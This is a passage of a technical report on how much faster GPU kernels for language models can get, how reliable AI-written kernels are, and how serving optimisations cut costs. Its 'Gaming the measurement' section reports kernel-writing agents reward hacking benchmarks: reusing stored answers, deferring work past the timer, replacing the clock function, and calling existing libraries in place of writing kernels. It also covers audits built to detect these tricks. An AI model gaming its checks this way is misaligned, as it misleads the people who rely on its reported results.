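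The mean scores that Qu and colleagues report don't show which types of work are furthest from the bound, because the score measures a kernel's excess time over the bound relative to the baseline's. They describe plain matrix multiplication as one of the furthest because its mean score, 0.766, is the lowest of the nine types they list. But if the baseline for a matrix multiplication takes 1.5 times the bound, a score of 0.766 puts the new kernel at 1.15 times the bound. Recurrent operations average 0.886, but if their baseline takes 20 times the bound, the new kernel still takes 3.4 times the bound, which leaves more headroom despite the higher score.

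Experts have worked on attention nearly as much as on matrix multiplication. FlashAttention-3, a 2024 paper on a version of FlashAttention for the H100, reported up to 740 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 75% of peak, for favourable sizes. The deployed kernel at Alibaba that reached only 36% of the attainable speed was working with vectors of 72 numbers. The chip's matrix units handle powers of two better, and the kernel also had to serve many other sizes. A version that an AI agent wrote for this case reached 42%. Even a mature operation can therefore have headroom of a factor of 2 or 3 when the input has an awkward shape.

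The low-precision problems are the clearest contrast. They depend on number formats and instructions that are new in NVIDIA's latest chips, and Qu and colleagues note that for most such combinations no library kernel uses these features yet. The gap was a factor of 38 starting from PyTorch, and a single AI system closed most of it within eight months of the benchmark's release. How much faster a kernel can get seems to depend largely on how much effort people or AI systems have already put into it.

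### Defensible ranges

The following ranges are judgements based on these measurements. Their lower ends allow for the possibility that no kernel can reach the bounds, which could account for about half of the measured ratio for most operations.

| Kind of kernel | Starting point | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplications, and attention in common sizes | Expert kernels in current use | 1.1× to 1.4× |
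| Attention in awkward sizes | Expert kernels in current use | 2× to 3× |
| Other operations at ordinary precision | Best kernels of late 2026 | 1.2× to 3× |
| New low-precision operations | Best kernels of late 2026 | 2× to 4× |
| Operations that nobody has tuned by hand | Optimised PyTorch | 5× to 40× |

Tiny kernels don't belong in the table, because their ratios mostly reflect the cost of starting them.

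The first premise is therefore true of much AI software, most clearly of software that is new or has few users. It is much weaker for the operations that take up most of the GPU time in a large service, which in Alibaba's traces are attention and matrix multiplication. An operator who already has expert kernels for these should expect better ones to run 1.1 to 3 times as fast, with the higher values only for unusual sizes and new number formats.

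## What AI-written kernels have gained, and how many gains are real

The second premise is that engineers or AI systems can close the gap between today's software and what the chips allow. Engineers have long been able to close part of it, but few people can write fast kernels, and the work is slow. The argument is stronger if AI can do it cheaply. Since early 2025, language models have written thousands of kernels, some of which run faster than specialists' code for the same job. But many of the published speedups are measured against slow code, and some of the kernels produce wrong results.

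### How an agent writes a kernel

Most systems run a language model in a loop in which it proposes a kernel, compiles it, checks the output, measures the speed and revises the code. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a typical version. The agent starts with a description of the operation, a list of input sizes, a slow but correct PyTorch program and a file containing an empty function. It fills in the function and submits it to an evaluator, which runs it on every input size, compares the results with the PyTorch program's and returns the running times. The agent can also use a profiler, a tool that measures how busy each part of the chip was, to find what is slowing the kernel down. It then edits the code and tries again, for up to 350 turns. The fastest version that passed every check becomes the final answer.

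The loop matters because a model's first attempt is often wrong. *AdaExplore* (Du, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small and now dated model. Its first attempt was correct for only 22% of KernelBench's short sequences of operations. When given 50 attempts at each problem and a list of rules learned from earlier failures, the model found a correct kernel for every problem, and the best ones ran 2.63 times as fast as eager PyTorch on average. The average rose to 3.11 with 100 attempts and 3.27 with 200. Du and colleagues see no clear sign of saturation, but the second doubling added only a third as much as the first.

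To make the list of rules, they had the model attempt 200 practice problems and condensed 1,178 recorded failures into 78 short warnings. Many are about things that Triton, a popular language for writing kernels, doesn't allow. The rules alone raised first-attempt success from 22% to 54%, so many of a weak model's failures come from ordinary programming errors rather than a lack of ideas for making kernels faster.

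During the search, the agent either patches an existing kernel or rewrites it with a different structure. In one published run, the first version ran at 0.70 times PyTorch's speed. A patch brought it to 0.85, a rewrite to 1.91, further patches to 2.42, and another rewrite to 3.61. This example probably overstates how much rewrites help. When Du and colleagues disabled them, the average speedup fell only from 2.63 to 2.60, apparently because the search already maintained several different kernels.

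### Early results and their baselines

In February 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that agents had made KernelBench programs 1.81 times as fast. According to a summary of that work, *AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding*, METR thought agents could compete with people on jobs worth less than about $500, but not on the kernels that large companies depend on. METR described its agents' kernels as "never as novel and sophisticated as the best open source kernels".

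Three months later, *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, 2025) compared AI-written kernels with PyTorch's standard ones on an Nvidia L40S. The AI-written kernels ran matrix multiplication 1.01 times as fast, softmax 1.12 times, a convolution 1.80 times and layer normalisation 4.84 times. The PyTorch reference programs all used 32-bit numbers, but the AI-written kernels could use less precise arithmetic if their output stayed within a tolerance of 0.01, so some of the speedup could come from lower precision. Companies also mostly serve large models at 16 bits or fewer, so PyTorch's 32-bit kernels weren't the ones experts had worked hardest to optimise.

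The measured speedup also depended on the baseline. A sequence of three operations ran 2.9 times as fast as eager PyTorch but only 1.9 times as fast as compiled PyTorch.

The 18.7-fold speedup of Fable's megakernel over PyTorch raises the same problem on a larger scale. It comes from KernelBench-Mega, a benchmark for kernels that fuse a whole block of a model. The test was a decode step of Kimi-Linear with 4-bit weights, according to Feedbagel's *KernelBench-Mega*. Manifund's *kernelbench an independent benchmark for ai automated gpu kernel engineering*, a funding proposal by the benchmark's maker, calls Fable's kernel the first genuine single-launch megakernel on the benchmark. He scores kernels against the chip's limits and publishes a full transcript of every run.

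A kernel's measured speedup can depend heavily on the baseline. In *Writing A Megakernel For LLM Decode*, the engineer emre570 describes a handwritten megakernel that replaces about 466 kernel launches per token with one. It took 3.49 milliseconds per token, about a seventh of the time that the serving program vLLM took in eager mode. But when vLLM used CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of launches once and replay it with little overhead, it was 1.65 times as fast as the megakernel. Fable's 18.7 might also shrink a good deal against a production serving program.

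### How a wrong kernel passes

A speedup also means little if the kernel computes the wrong thing. The usual test, as Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, describe it, runs the kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed size. It accepts the kernel if every output k is close to the reference value r:

|k − r| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |r|

This test works badly when the correct outputs are small. The softmax problem in the Stanford results of May 2025 has rows of 65,536 numbers. Softmax turns each row into positive fractions that add up to 1, so the average output is about 0.000015. A kernel that returned only zeros would pass on ordinary random inputs. Passing therefore doesn't show that the Stanford kernel is correct, though it may well be.

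METR removed 43 of KernelBench's 250 problems for defects of this kind, according to Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*. In some, every output was too small for the tolerance to detect an error. Others had the same answer for any input. The average of a softmax row, for example, is always 1 divided by the row's length.

Testing a single size misses another class of bug. A kernel usually processes its data in blocks of, say, 1,024 numbers. If a row has only 1,000, the last 24 positions are empty, and a softmax kernel has to fill them with minus infinity so that they contribute nothing. If it fills them with zeros instead, each adds 1 to a sum that should be about 1,650 for typical random inputs, making every output 1.4% too small. A test with rows of 1,024 can't catch this because there are no empty positions. Even a test with rows of 1,000 would miss it, because the outputs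 are far smaller than the tolerance.

This padding error is one of nine planted bugs in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026). Others include a missing factor of 0.5 and a forgotten square root. Tests that varied the inputs and compared the results with a 64-bit reference caught all nine bugs and passed all 15 correct kernels in the set.

Some bugs appear only when a program calls the kernel twice. Shah and Shrestha found a matrix multiplication kernel that returned its results in the same memory every time, so a second call would overwrite the first answer. Its recorded speedup was 4.04 times, partly because it avoided allocating new memory. A test that reads each answer before making the next call won't detect the bug.

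### How many accepted kernels are wrong

Shah and Shrestha applied ten stricter checks to 2,638 kernels that another project, Dr. Kernel, had accepted. Of these, 62.1% failed at least one check, and 39.5% had a failure that would remain at any tolerance. The standard test passed 93.7% of the same kernels.

The 39.5% depends heavily on one check, which tests how kernels handle NaN ("not a number", the result of an operation such as zero divided by zero) and infinity. Of the 1,043 kernels behind the figure, 868 failed this check by returning an ordinary number where the PyTorch program would have passed the NaN or infinity along. Without the check, the share falls to 8.7%. This failure can be serious in training, where a NaN is often the first sign that something has gone wrong, but it may never matter in a service whose inputs are all ordinary numbers.

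For inference, 8.7% is probably the better minimum for the share of kernels with a bug that matters. The true share is likely higher, because this figure leaves out most precision errors and wrong values at untested sizes. Of the kernels to which the check on other sizes applied, 18.1% failed. Shah and Shrestha also reviewed 31 disputed kernels by hand. They judged that 16 were plainly broken and 8 had real errors whose importance depends on the tolerance. The other 7 fell outside the scope of the strict figure.

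Neither percentage is a good estimate for the best current systems. The kernels come from a dataset for training a kernel-writing model, and nobody had selected them for use in a product. The broken kernels may still do harm, because a model trained on them can learn to write more.

In a second collection, from the company Sakana AI, Shah and Shrestha found problems in 43 of 213 kernels, not counting precision failures. Of these, 37 didn't work at other input sizes, and only one gave a wrong value in the main test. A kernel that works at a single size can still be usable if the serving program calls it only for that size, so how many kernels count as broken depends on what the operator needs.

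### Gaming the measurement

An agent rewarded for measured speed has a reason to keep tricks that improve the measurement without saving any work. On SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of the submissions from NVIDIA's own agents for such reward hacking. A kernel can store the answer from an earlier call and reuse it. It can return a result that the chip will compute only when something reads it, after the timing has ended. It can also replace the function that reads the clock.

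Another trick is to call an existing library when the task is to write a new kernel. Yang and colleagues gave general-purpose coding agents 30 operations from Alibaba's traces, and the models often called PyTorch instead of writing the kernel. Qwen3.7-Max passed 84.8% of the correctness tests but used the required kernel language in only 43.8% of cases. An operator who cares only about speed might not mind a kernel that calls a fast library, but such a kernel doesn't show whether AI can write a better one.

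*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) detects this by running the kernel, replacing the result of the suspicious library call with random noise, and running the kernel again. If the final answer changes, the kernel was relying on the library. Some calls are legitimate, so the audit also needs a list of those allowed for each task. A separate check records the clock functions before loading the kernel and looks for changes afterwards.

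### What strict checks cost

KernelAudit compared its audit with six existing validators on 716 kernels. Depending on the validator, 52% to 67% of the kernels it accepted failed the audit, excluding those the audit could not decide on. The rates in practice should be lower, because the pool included kernels built as test cases. Each validator also wrongly rejected between 5% and 12% of the kernels that passed the audit.

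In a second experiment, the team used each validator to choose kernels for 232 tasks. The six existing validators found a kernel for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of the chosen kernels were unsafe. The strict audit approved a kernel for only 62 tasks, or 27%. Of those kernels, 60 were clean, one was unsafe, and one had no independent review. An operator who relied on the audit would avoid nearly all the bad kernels but would have to keep the old code for the other 170 tasks, some of which probably had a good replacement in the pool.

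The alternative is to have an engineer examine whatever the automatic checks can't settle, but that gets expensive with long kernels. At 200 lines an hour, an engineer would need 35 hours to read a typical 7,000-line kernel from CompoundingKernel, and that review could easily cost more than the search that produced the kernel.

A kernel may also need more than one review, because a compiler change could alter its numerical results even if nobody edits its code. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) describes such a change, which OpenAI made to the Triton compiler. The compiler used to combine a multiplication and the addition after it into a single instruction, which rounds only once. OpenAI removed this step and put the instruction into its own kernels by hand. Other people's kernels didn't get the same fix, so their owners would have to test them again.

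Better tools could reduce these costs. Barber reports that the developers of TVM, an open compiler for AI models, are building automatic checks for errors in memory access and synchronisation. They have also used Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, to define the language in which TVM represents programs. A proof could cover every input size at once, which sampling cannot do. Someone would still have to specify how much rounding error is acceptable.

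### Against expert code

Speedups over code that specialists had already tuned are the most informative. The table includes results from KernelArc, the agent that Kundu and colleagues tested on matrix multiplication, and from a specialised agent that Yang and colleagues built at Alibaba.

| Operation | AI system | Expert code | Speed relative to expert code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and RMS normalisation | AdaExplore | FlashInfer library | 1.75× |
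| Whole model, Llama 3.2 1B | Together Compiler | Hand-written megakernel | 1.28× |
| Decode step over a compressed cache | Alibaba's agent | Alibaba's deployed kernel | 1.27× |
| Attention in an awkward size | Alibaba's agent | Alibaba's deployed kernel | about 1.2× |
| Large matrix multiplication | KernelArc | NVIDIA's cuBLAS | 1.03× |
| Small matrix multiplication | AdaExplore | NVIDIA's cuBLAS | 0.42× |
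| Attention during decode | AdaExplore | FlashInfer library | 0.15× |

AdaExplore's best result is for RMS normalisation, an operation that mostly moves data. Its kernel loads a whole row of 2,048 numbers at once and does all the work without going back to main memory. It finishes in 7.5 microseconds, while the expert version takes about 13. The gain is real, but RMS normalisation took only 2.5% of GPU time in Alibaba's traces, compared with 36% for the main attention operation.

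The attention kernel in the last row was 18 times as fast as PyTorch but 6.5 times slower than the expert kernel. It goes through the stored keys and values twice, while the expert kernel goes through them once, uses instructions new in the B200, and does part of the arithmetic in 8 bits. Du and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini only 50 attempts, so a current model would probably do better on both operations where AdaExplore lost. KernelArc, which worked from an expert's guide, slightly beat cuBLAS on a different matrix multiplication.

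Together Compiler, which uses agents to rewrite and fuse the kernels in a model's forward pass, has the strongest result for a complete model. Running Llama 3.2 1B on a B200, it produced 2,118 tokens a second, against 1,649 for hand-written megakernels, according to Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them*. If the model's 1.2 billion weights are stored in 16 bits, the chip could read them about 3,200 times a second, so the hand-written megakernels reached roughly half of that limit and the agents' kernels two-thirds. The same method might gain less on a large model, because Llama 3.2 1B is tiny by current standards and small models spend relatively more of their time on launches and other overheads that fusion removes.

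General-purpose agents did much worse on Alibaba's operations. The best of the six that Yang and colleagues tested reached 10.7% of the attainable speed, weighted by GPU time, and none matched the deployed kernels. Their specialised agent could draw on 298 files of example kernels and 244 optimisation documents, and could restart a stalled search with part of its history hidden. It raised one strong model's score from 0.28 to 0.42 and beat the hand-tuned kernels on both attention operations in the case study. The kernels had to be written in FlyDSL, a new language that the models had probably seen little of in training, which would make expert examples especially useful.

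D2K-Bench gives more direct evidence that current agents lack some of the experts' ideas. Li, Jiang and colleagues had models write each kernel twice, once from the task description alone and once with an added explanation of the expert design, but not its code. Three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, solved all 26 tasks, and the explanation made their kernels 1.47 times as fast on average. One task comes from Muon, a method for updating weights during training. The direct program does ten multiplications involving a large rectangular matrix. The expert design needs only four, because it does most of the computation on a smaller square matrix. An agent that doesn't think of this can use its whole budget tuning the slower method.

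Together AI's experiments seem to show the opposite. Barber reports that giving its agents a library of knowledge lowered the speedup by 25% to 31% for the same optimisation time. Strategies written by experts also did worse than the plain instruction "make this forward pass as fast as possible". The results may be compatible, because D2K-Bench supplies the right idea for the task, whereas an agent has to search a general library for anything relevant, which takes time it could spend on experiments. Barber also notes that the advice resembled what people considered good practice for agents about six months earlier, and newer models may no longer need it.

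### Writing the rest of the serving software

Kernels suit AI agents unusually well because, unlike much of the other software in a service, they come with a reference program and a number to improve. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's own agents finish research tasks without human help. The estimated success rate was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% on those that involved writing inference and serving code, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Across all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

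The 25% is the closest available figure for the whole job of making a service faster, and it comes from a company with some of the best models. It isn't a success rate for kernels alone, because serving code also includes the programs that schedule requests, manage caches and connect chips. It also depends on how hard the tasks are that OpenAI's researchers give the agents, and those may get harder as the agents improve.

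A low success rate matters much less when a program can recognise failure. Only 11 of AdaExplore's 50 attention kernels were correct, but nobody had to read the other 39. If an engineer has to review each attempt at a piece of serving code, a 25% success rate means four reviews for every success. At an hour each, that could take as long as writing the code by hand. Agents can also be expensive to run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up $23,000 a day in computing costs for them.

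AI can therefore cheaply close much of the gap, and sometimes beat experts, on new or neglected kernels that have a clear specification and a strict test. On large matrix multiplications and common forms of attention, the best evidence shows small gains over expert code, usually with expert guidance. AI still needs a lot of human help with the rest of the serving software, but OpenAI's overall success rate doubled in seven months, which suggests that this could change quickly.

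## From a faster kernel to a cheaper service

The third premise is that closing the gap makes a given level of capability much cheaper. A faster kernel must first lower the operator's own costs. Much of the speedup usually doesn't translate into savings, because a service spends only part of its time in any one kernel.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the size of the loss. If an operation takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

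speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose an operation takes 20% of a service's running time and an engineer makes it 5 times as fast. Out of every 100 milliseconds, the operation's time falls from 20 to 4, and the other 80 stay the same. The total is now 84 milliseconds, so the service runs 1.19 times as fast and costs 16% less. Even if the operation took no time, the service would run only 1.25 times as fast.

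AdaExplore's kernel for RMS normalisation is 1.75 times as fast as the expert version, but it would make a service like Alibaba's only about 1% faster, because the operation takes up little GPU time. Making the main attention operation 1.2 times as fast would make the service 6% faster.

The law can also be used in reverse, to estimate how much faster the kernels became from the total saving. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, had rewritten its production kernels, and that this and related work on the forward pass cut the cost of serving by 20%. This is the most direct evidence of how much kernel work lowers serving costs, although OpenAI gives no breakdown. A 20% cut means 1.25 times the output from the same chips. If kernels took up 80% of the serving time, the average kernel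 became 1.33 times as fast; if they took up half, it became 1.67 times as fast. Both are believable gains over code that experts had already tuned.

The formula assumes that the parts run one after another, but servers often overlap communication between chips with arithmetic. Speeding up the shorter of two overlapping jobs saves no time. The slowest part can also be outside the GPUs. In one set of SemiAnalysis results, it was the program that routes requests to the chips.

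### Speed for one user, output per chip

Both the share of time a kernel takes and the trade-off between token speed and cost depend on the batch size. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. The tenfold increase in speed therefore made each token about thirty times as expensive.

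A speed record at batch size one may save very little money, because starting and synchronising kernels takes a roughly fixed time per step. If that time is 2 milliseconds of a 5-millisecond step for one user, removing it makes generation 1.67 times as fast. With several hundred users, the step might take 40 milliseconds, and removing the same 2 milliseconds would make generation about 5% faster.

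TileRT compiles a model's entire decode step into one persistent kernel. Running GLM-5 on eight B200s, it generated 340 tokens a second for a single user, while the fastest conventional result was 181, on newer GB300 chips. But TileRT serves only one request at a time. Counting prompt tokens, it processed 160 tokens a second per GPU, while a conventional GB300 service with 12 users processed about 240 per GPU and still gave each user 154 tokens a second. TileRT makes sense for customers who will pay for speed, and two companies already sell it that way.

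A speedup can cut cost by a larger factor than it raises speed, because an operator can use the extra speed to run bigger batches. SemiAnalysis' figures for DeepSeek R1 on a B300 were $0.37 per million tokens at 167 tokens a second per user and $0.08 at 95. If an operator has promised users 167 tokens a second, and a new method makes every answer 1.76 times as fast, even in large batches, the operator can move to the batch size that used to give 95. The cost per million tokens then falls from $0.37 to less than $0.08. An operator who already runs the largest batches can't get this extra saving.

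### What each serving method saves

Continuous batching fills each place in a batch with a waiting request as soon as the previous one finishes. If eight requests have answers of 100, 200 and so on up to 800 tokens, a server that waits for the longest answer before admitting new requests fills only 56% of its places on average. Refilling each place immediately gives up to 1.8 times the output. There is no gain if all the answers have the same length or no requests are waiting.

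Speculative decoding saves reads of the weights by having the large model check several drafted tokens in one pass. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, give the time per token as

(drafting time + checking time) / tokens gained per round

When the large model rejects a drafted token, it also discards all the drafted tokens after it, and it always adds one token of its own. If each of three drafted tokens has an 80% chance of being accepted, each round of drafting and checking produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 2.95 tokens on average. When memory limits speed, checking four positions takes about as long as an ordinary step. If drafting adds a tenth of a step's time, the service becomes 2.7 times as fast. When arithmetic limits speed, checking four positions can take four times as long, and the same draft would then make the service about 28% slower.

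Measurements mostly follow this pattern. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested the method in vLLM and found that its speedup on one small Llama model fell from 1.73x to 1.21x as the batch grew from 1 to 128. They note that earlier studies often used a batch of one. In *AgentSpec* (2026), a speedup of more than 2.5x at a batch size of one became a slowdown at batch sizes above 32. But in *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B gained more from speculation in large batches. With long conversations, reading the caches can keep memory the bottleneck even when the batch is large. So the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that operators shouldn't combine speculation with large batches is too strong.

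DSpark partly avoids this problem by checking fewer drafted tokens when the servers are busy. Cheng and colleagues report that, on live traffic for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it produced answers 60% to 85% faster than DeepSeek's older form of speculative decoding at the same total output.

Separating prefill from decode puts the two phases on different groups of chips. New prompts then don't interrupt answers in progress, as they do on shared chips, and the operator can tune each group for its own work. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that separation raised output per GPU at almost every speed per user on NVIDIA's chips. On AMD's MI355X it helped only with large batches and slow answers, probably because of poorly optimised kernels. With separation, the server must also send each cache over the network, and one group sits partly idle whenever the mix of prompts and answers changes.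 A small service may not have enough traffic to keep both groups busy.

Prompt caching stores the keys and values of a prompt so that a later request with the same beginning can skip that part of prefill. It suits coding agents, which repeatedly resend a growing history. In the agent traces that SemiAnalysis collected, the median prompt had 140,000 tokens, and up to 99.2% of a typical prompt could come from a cache. A change near the beginning makes the stored keys and values after it unusable, so OpenAI's agent software adds new material only at the end.

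Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.6, under which storing a prompt costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it back costs 0.1 times. Sending a prompt twice therefore costs 1.35 times the normal price of sending it once, instead of 2 times, but a prompt that nobody reuses costs 25% extra. Caching doesn't make the answer cheaper. For the average request of 6,000 tokens in and 800 out, with output at five times the input price, reading 56% of the prompt from a cache would cut the bill by about 30%, ignoring the cost of storage.

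KV-cache compression and lower precision both reduce the bytes the chip has to store and read. We can estimate how much each could save using the earlier example of a B200 with full memory serving a 70-billion-parameter model, starting from 8-bit weights and a cache of 278 megabytes per conversation.

| Change | Conversations | Memory reads per step | Arithmetic per step | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
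| None | 395 | 22.5 ms | 12.3 ms | 17,600 |
| Cache half the size | 790 | 22.5 ms | 24.6 ms | 32,100 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 521 | 22.5 ms | 16.2 ms | 23,200 |
| Both | 1,043 | 22.5 ms | 32.4 ms | 32,100 |
| Both, and arithmetic at twice the rate | 1,043 | 22.5 ms | 16.2 ms | 46,400 |

Halving the cache gives 1.83 times the output. Halving it again would add nothing, because arithmetic is now the limit. Storing the weights in 4 bits would nearly double the speed for a single user, but here it gives only 1.32 times the output, because most of the memory traffic comes from the caches. Lower precision also reduces quality, by an amount that is hard to measure. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly higher at 8 bits than at 4 on a school mathematics test, but the test is too easy to reveal much.

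### Why the gains don't multiply

In the table, halving the cache gives 1.83 times the output, and also storing the weights in 4 bits adds nothing further. Together the two changes would give 2.4 times the output if their gains multiplied. They don't multiply because both changes work by letting the chip use idle arithmetic capacity, and halving the cache already uses all of it.

Speculative decoding needs the same idle arithmetic capacity. According to *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025), using all of that capacity would give the largest possible speedup. In the starting service, arithmetic takes 12.3 of every 22.5 milliseconds, so speculation could multiply output by at most 1.83. It could not raise output once the smaller cache lets the service use all of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

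When changes relieve different limits, their combined speedup can exceed the product of their separate speedups. In the last row of the table, the chip also does arithmetic twice as fast, as some chips can with 4-bit numbers, and output reaches 2.6 times the starting point.

Software can prevent optimizations that work separately from working well together. Patel and colleagues found that 4-bit numbers, running prefill separately from decode, and spreading experts over many chips each performed reasonably on AMD's hardware. When all three were combined, AMD's chips were no longer competitive with NVIDIA's, although modeling by both SemiAnalysis and AMD had predicted that the combination should beat a single server.

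How much an operator saves also depends on how it was already running the service. Patel and colleagues report that multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding built into the model, cut the cost of one R1 service from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens. That 4.4-fold reduction is far larger than the speedups Liu and colleagues measured, probably because the cost comparison holds the speed per user fixed, which lets the faster service also use a bigger batch. A service that already ran large batches would save much less.

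### OpenAI's savings

The Information reported in June 2026 that OpenAI engineers had found a way to more than halve the cost of running existing models. They applied it to ChatGPT for visitors without an account, and at one point that service needed only a couple of hundred Nvidia GPUs.

The report relies on one person who knew of the internal discussions, and it doesn't identify the method. The possibilities it lists include lower precision, caching, batching, and sending some questions to cheaper models. Sending questions to cheaper models would save money without making any model run more efficiently. Visitors without accounts also generate little traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* notes that the earlier number of GPUs is unknown and that the saving may not carry over to the full product. It is plausible that costs halved for this part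 of the service, but it would be a mistake to assume the same for OpenAI's total costs.

OpenAI's own figures from July are smaller. Besides the 20% from kernels, it reports that a better draft model increased "token-generation efficiency" by more than 15%. If both gains applied in full to the same costs, the chips would produce 1.44 times as much and the cost would fall by 30%. OpenAI also credits load balancing with a dramatic reduction but gives no figure.

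A day later, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts. The price of Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, fell by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%, while Sol's stayed the same. At a constant margin, Luna's cut would require costs to fall fivefold, and the published gains are far too small to explain that. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions growing pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Some of the cut may come from a smaller margin.

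### Software gains on the same chips

InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public benchmark, repeatedly tests the same models on the same chips as the serving software changes, which separates software gains from those of new hardware. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks one large model for six weeks after its release, and SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* covers another on AMD's chips. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports a result from MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which vendors submit their own entries.

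| Chip and model | Period | Gain in output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, DeepSeek R1 | 4 months | none | Patel and colleagues |
| GB200, DeepSeek R1 | just over a month | 1.2× at maximum output | Patel and colleagues |
| B200, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 weeks | about 1.7× | Shan and colleagues |
| B200, DeepSeek R1 | 4 months | up to 2× | Patel and colleagues |
| GB300, DeepSeek R1 | 6 months | 2.8× | NAND Research |
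| B300, DeepSeek V4 Pro | under a week | 3× | Shan and colleagues |
| MI355X, Qwen3.5 | 3 months | 4.9× | SemiAnalysis |
| MI355X, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about a month | over 100× | Shan and colleagues |

The hundredfold gain started from a service that barely worked, giving each user one or two tokens a second. AMD's engineers replaced slow PyTorch code with proper kernels and switched the experts from 8-bit to 4-bit weights. The H200's software, by contrast, had been close to the theoretical peak since the first test, so it had almost no room to improve.

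The 1.7 for the B200 is probably the most useful figure for a working service. Shan and colleagues measured it at a fixed 50 tokens a second per user, with the power per chip unchanged. It reflects better scheduling and a wider spread of experts across chips, as well as better kernels. InferenceX tests public software, so a laboratory with its own well-tuned engine may have less to gain.

Vendors' headline figures tend to come from the response speeds at which the gains are largest. According to IT-Online, NVIDIA claims that software made the GB200 up to 5 times as fast in four months, but only for services that give each user very fast answers. The table's figure of 1.2 times for the same chip covers a shorter period and applies at maximum output, where fixed delays matter least.

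New chips bring larger gains than most of these. Patel and colleagues found that the latest Blackwell systems produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the older Hopper chips at 40 tokens a second per user, and 65 times as many at 116 tokens a second. This comparison also includes the effects of 4-bit arithmetic and much faster links between chips. The gain at the higher speed is so large partly because Hopper can reach that speed only with very small batches.

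### DeepSeek's day of traffic

DeepSeek has published data that few other operators have, covering 24 hours of real traffic in February 2025 and the chips that served it. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures. The service received 608 billion prompt tokens, 56.3% of them from a cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Each server of eight H800 chips handled an average of 73,700 prompt tokens a second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens a second in decode. The Decoder reports that the service used 226.75 servers on average. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the day's cost was $87,072.

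At the stated rates, generating the day's output takes 131 servers running all day and processing the prompts takes 95, which together almost exactly match the reported total. The rates must therefore already include idle time on servers assigned to users. Decode costs $0.30 per million output tokens, and prefill costs $0.06 per million prompt tokens, including cached ones.

Decode took 58% of the server time. By Amdahl's law, doubling decode speed without changing prefill would make the whole service 1.41 times as fast, and increasing decode speed by 15% would make the service 8% faster.

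Benchmarks can show higher throughput than a production service achieves. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source copy of DeepSeek's system that reached 22,300 output tokens a second per server of H100s, 50% more than DeepSeek's average. But every test prompt had 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's servers read an average of 4,989 tokens of cache for each token they wrote. LMSYS puts its cost at $0.20 per million output tokens. That matches the cost of the decoding chips alone at $2 an hour each, so it seems to leave out prefill.

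DeepSeek also calculated a profit of 545% over cost, assuming it charged R1's list price for every token. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* points out that its real revenue was "substantially lower" because the company charged for only some of its services. The calculation also leaves out the cost of servers that DeepSeek moves to research at night, when demand is low. An operator without other work for its chips would have to pay for them while they sat idle. Morph's *DeepSeek V4 Quick Reference* estimates that a rented B200 server produces tokens at $0.12 per million when fully busy and $0.40 when busy 30% of the time. Keeping such a server fully busy instead of 30% busy would save more than any kernel improvement that OpenAI has reported.

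### The range on unchanged hardware

For services that already worked, the gains on unchanged hardware range from nothing to about a factor of 3, over periods of up to six months. The largest of these gains came on new chips and newly released models, whose software had received little tuning. The fivefold and hundredfold gains came from AMD systems that started far behind. It is reasonable to expect a large, well-run service to get 1.2 to 2 times the output from the same chips, which would lower its cost per token by 17% to 50%. OpenAI's figures for July fall within this range, and its reported halving is at or just beyond the upper end. Repeating such a gain every six months would be much harder, because the first round of tuning removes the easiest waste.

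## How fast the price of a given capability falls

An operator with good serving software might get up to twice the output from the same chips after a round of tuning. Prices have fallen much faster than that for customers, because they can also switch to a newer model that does the same job for less.

Researchers usually measure the price of a capability as the lowest price at which any available model reaches a fixed benchmark score. They multiply the number of tokens each model uses per question by its price per token, then record the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date.

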